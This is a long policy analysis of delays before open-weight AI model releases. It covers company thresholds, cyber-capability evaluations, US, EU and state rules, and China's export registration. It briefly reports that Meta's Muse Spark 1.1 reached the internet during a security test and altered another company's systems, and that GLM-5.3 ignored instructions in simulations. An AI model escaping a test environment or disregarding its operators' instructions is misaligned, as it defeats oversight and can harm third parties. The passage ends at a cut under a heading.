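OpenAI postponed the release a second time in July, about a week before the new launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman wanted more safety tests and a closer look at "high-risk areas", and didn't set a new date. Aidan Clark, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said the standard had to be high because this model "can't be deprecated".

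OpenAI published the model on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later, along with the worst-case test that put it below the company's High threshold. This is the best-documented case of a developer checking a threshold before publishing weights. Because Altman had left the date open, OpenAI could have kept the model private after a bad result without missing a deadline. Outsiders can't tell whether an early result prompted the delay or how much of the testing happened during it.

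OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, at almost the same time as the July postponement, and OpenAI wouldn't have wanted to follow it with a weaker one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, so its paying customers soon had a better model than the free one. The published tests support the safety explanation but don't rule out the commercial one.

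### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Axios reported at the launch of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 that Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company was surprised by how good the model became at exploiting them, and wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning real flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, so all of the improvement came from later training.

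Customers could use the hosted model straight away, but Z.ai limited the model's most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to the business news site KrASIA. The company announced the release of the weights on 28 August. It said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The Italian firm noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, but NIST, as cited in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), also puts the gap between hosted access and the weights' release at two weeks.

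Z.ai's delay appears to be a safety measure, because the company named a specific danger and restricted access because of it. But Z.ai chose the length of the delay at launch, before it had the results, and Axios mentions no finding that would have cancelled the release. The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI calls for a worst-case fine-tuning test before an open release. The model card gives scores for coding, hacking and other skills, but no results from such a test.

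Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with about 320 billion parameters, while it was still withholding the full model's weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, by noze's count.

A safety delay can also be good for business. Customers who wanted the full model had to use Z.ai's service for two more weeks, and a warning that a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately also advertises it. KrASIA calls cybersecurity a "new selling point" for the company. Z.ai's shares nonetheless closed down 3.6% that day.

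The licence is just as hard to interpret. It lets almost anyone use, change and sell the model, but according to noze, companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must first pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. The review might reveal poor controls at a large cloud provider. But a small hosting company could serve the same model to criminals without any review, and the companies above the revenue limit are also the ones most able to take Z.ai's customers.

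Outside tests after the release suggest that the two weeks did little to make the public model safer. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had evaluated, about four months behind the American frontier. In Anthropic's tests, it completed an exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. In October the security firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate simulations.

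OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI doubted this in its article because Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. This was a reasonable point about Kimi K3, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 soon made it out of date.

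The same article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that its control would end once it published the weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 as planned, four days after a clear warning about the model's cyber risks. According to the trade publication Forkast (2026), the British and American assessment found that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive cyber operations. NIST also noted that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model for hacking.

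Moonshot was more cautious with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it, though no published threshold is known to have required this. The released model still performed about as well as a closed model from June in AISI's simulated network attacks.

The eleven-day gap before each release may have had a commercial purpose. The technology newsletter Interconnected argues that Moonshot almost certainly can't meet demand unless other companies host its models too, and that it can use its licence to negotiate a share of their revenue. A short period as the only host would give it time to make those deals.

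Amazon has published safety results for some of its closed models. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Nova Premier against the company's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They used benchmarks, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and studies of how much it helped people with such tasks, and concluded that it was safe to release.

Nova Premier was a hosted model, so Amazon could rely on controls it doesn't have for Ergo, its open-weight model. It isn't clear whether Amazon put Ergo through the same tests as Nova Premier, or retrained it to bring out its most dangerous abilities, before publishing the weights. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon followed its own framework.

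### Keeping the best models for paying customers

Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but for a long time it sold only hosted access to the strongest ones. The newsletter AI Central dates this policy to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max came out without weights. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* describes the whole Max series as closed before August 2026. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable for paid access. It later launched three closed models in three days. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Qwen3.7-Max also stayed closed.

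In August 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the following week. Yicai calls this a change of business strategy. The decision is good evidence that Alibaba hadn't kept its earlier models closed for safety reasons, since a company that thought Qwen3.7-Max was too dangerous to publish would have had even more reason to withhold its successor. In Z.ai's tests, Qwen3.8-Max was about as good at finding known flaws as the closed Claude Opus 4.8.

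Meta, which had built a large following with its open Llama models, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. *Life After Llama*, from DeepLearning.AI, links the change to Meta's plans for its own products and its attempt to win business customers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The launch followed an expensive hiring campaign and a $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI. Axios had reported in April that Meta would release closed versions first for both safety and competitive reasons. Releasing the hosted version first serves both purposes, so the length of the delay before an open release can't show which mattered more.

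On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights. Five days later it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta compared Muse Glimmer with rivals whose names indicate 27 and 31 billion parameters, and worked with computer and chip companies to make it run well on their hardware. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the release to ask for fewer obstacles to American open models (Fortune, 2026).

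Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October. If that was the promised version, people waited 71 days for the weights. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Their weights can't have been public then, because Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model.

Meta released Muse Spark openly once it had a stronger model to sell, much as xAI published Grok 2 after moving on to Grok 3. This practice also keeps Meta's open models less capable than its closed ones, which has some safety value whatever the motive. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its release thresholds, but it isn't known to have said that Muse Wonder failed them.

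### Have the commitments stopped anyone?

One explanation for the lack of permanently withheld models is that no company has yet wanted to publish a model above its own threshold, so the companies' promises have been kept but not tested. gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold even after worst-case fine-tuning. Closed models should reach the thresholds first, since open models trail them by months. This happened at OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as a High model for biology. The company kept it behind safeguards on its own servers and had no plan to publish the weights.

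The less favourable explanation is that the commitments haven't constrained anyone. The companies that published the models that were best at hacking had no known threshold or didn't cite one, and Meta dropped "Do not release" six months before it published Muse Spark Open. The best open model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% in June 2026 to 32.2% in July and 54.4% in August, as each developer went ahead with its release and raised the baseline for the next one.

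For hacking, the less favourable explanation fits the evidence better. GLM-5.3 completes exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the general public. Under Meta's April framework, a model can count as high-risk just for producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3, an open model, has therefore plausibly reached a level at which another company's policy would have required further precautions, and its developer held it back for two weeks.

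The first explanation is harder to dismiss for biology. OpenAI's tests were detailed, and there is little public evidence that any open model has crossed a comparable threshold. But few developers have published adversarial fine-tuning tests, so some models may have crossed one without outsiders knowing.

These commitments would pass a convincing test if a developer planned an open release, found that the model exceeded its threshold, and cancelled the release despite the disadvantage to itself. This may already have happened in private, because a company can abandon an unannounced model without telling anyone. Developers could disclose each such decision in a short notice that gives the threshold and the model's result but omits details that would help an attacker.

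## Government review before release in the United States and Europe

No law in the United States or the European Union makes a developer wait a set number of days before publishing a model's weights. The US government has a voluntary review, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models. Three American states require large developers to publish safety documents or report incidents. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks before release, but no official has to approve the result.

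### The NTIA's choice to monitor

The NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, studied restrictions on open weights in a 2024 report to President Biden. One chapter, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, considered banning the publication of some weights, licensing the firms allowed to have them, and having an agency approve a model's licence terms before release. It also considered mandatory staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks.

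In a comment to the NTIA, the risk researcher Anthony Barrett had proposed something close to a waiting period. Developers would first offer hosted or otherwise controlled access, and would publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. The NTIA saw that restrictions might keep dangerous abilities from some people, but it also expected restrictions to slow safety research and push investment abroad. The risks would remain if other countries kept publishing.

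NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. In 2024, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted officials to set a threshold for each risk in advance, and to consider acting once the added risk of open weights substantially outweighed the added benefit.

Monitoring may show that an open model is dangerous only after its weights are public. The NTIA's answer was to test closed models as an early warning. It called the open-weight lag, the time before open models catch up, the "policymaking runway". AISI estimated in July 2026 that this runway is four to seven months for hacking, so a government that starts writing rules when a closed model shows a new ability has little time to finish them.

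### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration began with agreements between CAISI and individual companies. In May 2026 it announced that models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would be tested before release under agreements based on Biden-era deals, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

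The order that Trump signed on 2 June rules that out. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing them. Instead, it told agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
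- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives the government the full period, the partners could have it on 31 March under the signed order, or on 30 May under the draft. The next stage, when only the partners have the model, most resembles a defender-first window, but the order sets no length for it, so the developer could end it after a day or a year. The order also has no rule for counting the 30 days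 when a developer releases a model openly without using partners first.

The cut from 90 days matters more now that labs release models more often. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a lab would have its next model ready before the government finished a 90-day review of the last one.

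The order's test covers only hacking. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, wants it to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI that does its own research and development. Otherwise the government may not anticipate those dangers. The gap is serious for anyone designing a delay, because the case for a long wait is strongest for biological risks.

### Why the August framework leaves out open models

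Officials described the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next day. Sources told the Daily Signal that the administration might add open-weight models to the framework later.

The government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders know about the exemption only from such reports. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to release it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still private that month. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, saw good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. By contrast, the NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government set criteria for which models to test before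 their weights became widely available, and publish the results where possible.

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exemption. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a review of those safeguards would achieve little. The administration also wants American companies to publish more open models that can compete with China's, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had said it was looking for ways to build them. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also attributes the exemption to a political campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which began by opposing restrictions on Chinese models.

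The commercial reason explains the exemption better than the technical one. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, it makes sense to test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This testing is more useful before an open release than before a hosted one, because the developer can't correct a mistake once the weights are public.

MacCarthy would include open models because they pose many of the same risks in ordinary use. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. When he wrote, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. He sees no sense in exempting Muse Spark 1.2 from tests just because Meta had chosen to publish it.

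His reply to the point about safeguards is weaker. He notes that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning a hosted model or training a copy on its answers. But a provider can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or ban the account, and it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. He also wants to go well beyond testing and ban open models that fail. He thinks the US could enforce a ban against the websites and cloud companies that supply the weights, but would need China's cooperation to enforce it more widely.

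The exemption may not help every open developer. If customers treat a government review as a mark of quality, companies that can't get one will be at a disadvantage. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that critics warn a secret rulebook may let the US government decide who gets a head start.

R&D World interpreted the June order more mildly, suggesting that cheap open-weight models simply fell below its threshold for the time being. Simon Mattias Koser, an AI executive it interviewed, said that small models couldn't yet find security flaws independently. GLM-5.3, an open model released about ten weeks later, completed exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview. It isn't small, but it was far more capable than the models in that discussion. An exemption for all open models now covers some that the government would probably want to test if they were closed.

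### How the GPT-5.6 request worked

On 24 June, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request, which concerned cybersecurity, came out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office.

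The June order was three weeks old at the time, and agencies hadn't finished the voluntary framework. The order mentions jointly choosing trusted partners, but approving each customer gives officials much more control than that wording suggests.

OpenAI had no legal duty under the order to agree. But twelve days earlier, the government had issued the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, so any company that received a voluntary request that month knew that a compulsory order could take its models offline too. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly wrote that the order was voluntary in form but had mandatory implications. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, so the pressure is an inference from the timing and from the powers the government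 had just used.

Officials can approve customers one at a time only while the developer hosts the model. Before an open-weight release, they would have to ask the developer to postpone publication altogether. An American company with government contracts or overseas customers might well agree, but a Chinese developer has much less reason to.

An informal request also makes the length of a delay hard to predict. The government published no test that GPT-5.6 had to pass and no deadline for its own decision. A developer in that position can't plan its launch, and outsiders can't judge whether the extra time protected anyone.

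### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should monitor models for hacking, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment.

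Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the 31st of that month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

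The Accord presumably covers some open releases, because every company that signed it except Anthropic has published model weights, and Mascellino reports no exception for open models. But none of the reported commitments requires a company to finish an audit before it publishes a particular model. Meta could hire its auditor by the deadline and publish a new model's weights the next day without breaking its pledge. Monitoring during deployment is also of little use once people run the model on their own machines.

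The six signatories also do not include many of the developers that matter most here, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December.

A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could still recommend something firmer. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has urged the task force to address the security of open-weight models, according to *CFR outlines priorities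 for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

### What Congress could change

The June order disclaims the power to stop a release. Congress could create that power, but any law that blocks publication would face a free-speech challenge. The proposals differ in what the government would have to show to stop a release.

| Proposal | What could stop or postpone open release | What the government would have to show |
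|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | A ban on releasing a model outside the federal testing programme | That the developer hadn't complied with the programme |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | A ban on certain kinds of AI | That the model was superintelligent or had a listed "precursor" trait |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, 2026 | A court order | An imminent catastrophic risk |

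Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers would therefore have to delay release until they had complied, even if the government had not shown that the model was dangerous, but they would not need to pass the tests.

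Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter measure in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill's list of precursor traits would outlaw existing AI. If so, the bill would impose a permanent ban rather than a waiting period, on hosted models as well as open ones.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, puts the heaviest burden on the government. The Next Web reported that officials could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard might work for a hosted model, which a court could order the company to switch off when an attack seemed close, but it suits open weights badly. Before release, the danger may be that someone will use the model to build a weapon a year later, which a judge might not consider imminent. Once the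 danger is imminent, an order against the developer can't recall the copies already downloaded. A better standard for open release would depend on how likely serious harm is over the whole period in which people could use the weights.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, but developers can publish the report on the same day, so the law does not impose a waiting period.

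California's law may give legal force to a wait that a company has promised. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework said it would hold back a dangerous model's weights for 90 days, California could fine it for publishing them on day 60. The company could avoid the fine by changing the framework beforehand and publishing a justification. The maximum fine is also tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out the law to influence AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad.

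New York nearly went further with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

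Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. At one release every 49 days, a developer would release about seven models between audits, so the auditor would usually examine a release decision after the weights were public.

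Congress may override parts of these laws. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and Anthropic's leaked draft would also override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode California's penalty for breaking a published framework without replacing it, a company that broke its promise to wait would again risk mainly its reputation.

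### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act treats open models in almost the opposite way to the August framework. It exempts most open models from some paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Inkling, at roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵, would be just above the EU threshold and well below California's.

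The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

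A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet these duties. A company that signs it agrees to decide before release whether the model's risks are acceptable, and to release the model only if they are. The company also gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the release date. Outside evaluators should test the model too, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations.

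One safeguard the code suggests is a waiting period, in which a signatory widens access in stages, for example by not offering the weights for download at first. The code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute the model. A strict reading of this provision would make it hard to justify publishing a dangerous model whose only safeguard was training to refuse harmful requests.

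The EU requires companies to do certain work before release, but it sets no waiting period after they submit their report, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve it. Any delay therefore comes from the work itself. Four weeks of evaluation would take longer than the eleven days between Kimi K3's hosted launch and its open release, but a company can do the work during development and then publish immediately.

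The timing is also awkward when a company offers a hosted model before releasing its weights. Offering the hosted model in the EU places it on the market, so the main report is due then. If that report relies on filters and account bans, publishing the weights later would undermine its reasoning, and a signatory should redo the assessment. But a company that wanted to publish quickly could argue that the model hadn't changed. The code would be clearer if it required a new report before a company openly releases any model it has deployed in closed form.

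The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, only a restriction before publication would be very effective, and officials would have to base it on what they learned from the company's report or the hosted service. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. It must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

### Mandatory testing and the queue

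In the July reply that Anthropic published, Amodei called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The tests would show whether open release adds risk and whether the developer can reduce it. He thinks testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

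David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests and approval while China's developers faced no such limits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that more than 3,000 restaurants compete in San Francisco despite food safety rules. Sacks also accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and exempt smaller ones.

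Kahn's comparison shows that regulation can coexist with competition, but not how long the queue for review would be, which depends on how many models need testing. Six companies each releasing a frontier model every 49 days would submit about 45 a year. If each review took 30 days, about four would be under way at any time, which a well-funded agency could probably manage. If the rule also covered modified versions, such as the many thousands based on Alibaba's Qwen models, the agency couldn't keep up.

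Even a modest shortage of testers would cause long delays. If three models arrived each month and the agency could review only two, six models would be waiting after six months, and the review of the newest would not finish for another three. Sacks's objection is strongest against a rule with a broad scope and no deadline.

Congress could give the agency a deadline, but it would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic permission would protect developers from a slow regulator, but a dangerous model might be released because nobody had time to test it. Automatic refusal could turn a staff shortage into an indefinite ban. Automatic permission is easier to accept for a hosted model, because officials can finish the tests later and ask the company to withdraw it. For an open-weight model, the law could let the developer offer a hosted version when the deadline passes but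 require it to keep the weights private for one short, final extension.

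## China's registration and licensing of large open-weight models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a Chinese waiting period would delay more of them than an American or European one. China has no waiting period yet. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese developers have had to register before they export certain AI technologies. A draft rule would also require a licence to publish the weights of the largest models, but the government has promised to grant that licence automatically.

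### The two parts of Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The announcement also temporarily required exports of the listed technologies to be registered, effective on publication.

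| | Registration duty | Draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 16 October 2026 | Open for comment until 15 November; no final version known by early December |
| What the exporter must do | Enter the details on a ministry website before exporting | Apply for a licence if the technology is restricted; never export it if it is prohibited |
| When it ends | When the revised catalogue takes effect | No end date, but the ministries can add or remove technologies |

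A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also require registration.

The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology's intended use, and the export's value. These details suit a contract between two companies better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination and usually no price. Exporters also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so a developer that misjudges this might publish without registering.

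### Which models the draft would restrict

Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, lists three tests for large models. A model would be restricted if it met any one of them:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is about the same as California's and ten times the European Union's. The parameter threshold may cover more open models, because many of them use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, which reduces the compute needed to train them. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Inkling, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time and trained on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted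 because of its size.

Rong writes that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test therefore makes it harder to avoid the rule by building a slightly smaller model, but Rong doesn't specify which ranking counts. A developer that published its weights on launch day might not know the model's rank until after the export.

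None of these tests measures how dangerous a model is. The draft has separate tests for training data, which are explained in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Companies could not export a model trained on China's "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", whatever its size. These categories protect national data security, so they could apply to a small and harmless model.

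### Why publishing weights counts as export

In CCTV News's (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer session, the commerce ministry's spokesperson set out the principle that a company exports a model if restricted technology moves abroad from China. Anyone abroad can download published weights, but foreign customers of a hosted model never receive them.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
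|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, app, website or online software | Not a technology export |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs it abroad in other ways, such as on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with no general promise of an automatic licence |

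The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Caixin's (财新网) *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) distinguishes models already published from future open releases, which get automatic licences. A developer therefore can't avoid the licence by publishing first, because publication is the export that needs one.

The exemption is less clear for a new version of a published model. If it covered everything built on a published model, the government could not regulate improvements from later training, such as GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The more natural reading is that only the weights already published are exempt, so the improved version would need its own licence.

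### A 2.8-trillion-parameter model under the rules

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot published its weights in July, before the announcement, so they are exempt. Suppose that the draft becomes final without changes and a Chinese developer then finishes a new model of the same size:

1. The developer launches the hosted service. This isn't a technology export, so it can sell access worldwide straight away.
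2. It checks the training data. If it used core data, it can't export the weights at all.
3. It checks the other tests. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is restricted whatever its compute or rank.
4. It applies for a licence to publish the weights. The ministry has promised automatic approval for open releases.
5. It publishes. The weights are now in the public domain, and the rules no longer cover them.

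Only the fourth step could cause a delay. Neither the main text of the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers set a minimum wait or a deadline for issuing the licence. The spokesperson used a phrase that means roughly "export as soon as you report", but qualified it with "basically", which leaves room for exceptions.

The procedure could also hinder a defender-first window. A developer that gave a foreign security laboratory the unpublished weights to test, with the model's refusals removed, would be exporting restricted technology to one recipient. Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, but a safety test might not qualify. Publishing the weights to everyone could then be easier than giving one laboratory an early copy. Foreign defenders could still use the hosted version, since that isn't an export.

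The temporary registration duty applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, 19 days after the duty began. People's Daily (人民日报) praised it as the world's largest open model in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), but did not mention registration. Moonshot published the weights eleven days after announcing the model, about the same interval as for Kimi K3, which it released before the duty existed. If Moonshot did register, the process doesn't seem to have slowed the release.

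### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, had registered. The duty to register had then existed for six days, so neither registration can have taken longer than that. The post didn't name the models or say when the companies applied.

English-language coverage made this sound more like permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the post as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording is closer to saying that they completed the registration formalities, the open release and the overseas licensing. That describes a company filing a form and going ahead, and doesn't show that an official judged either model safe. Neither company had replied to Reuters' questions when the article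 came out.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the registrations, so the registrations also didn't give DeepSeek its first access to foreign markets.

### How the talks led to automatic licences

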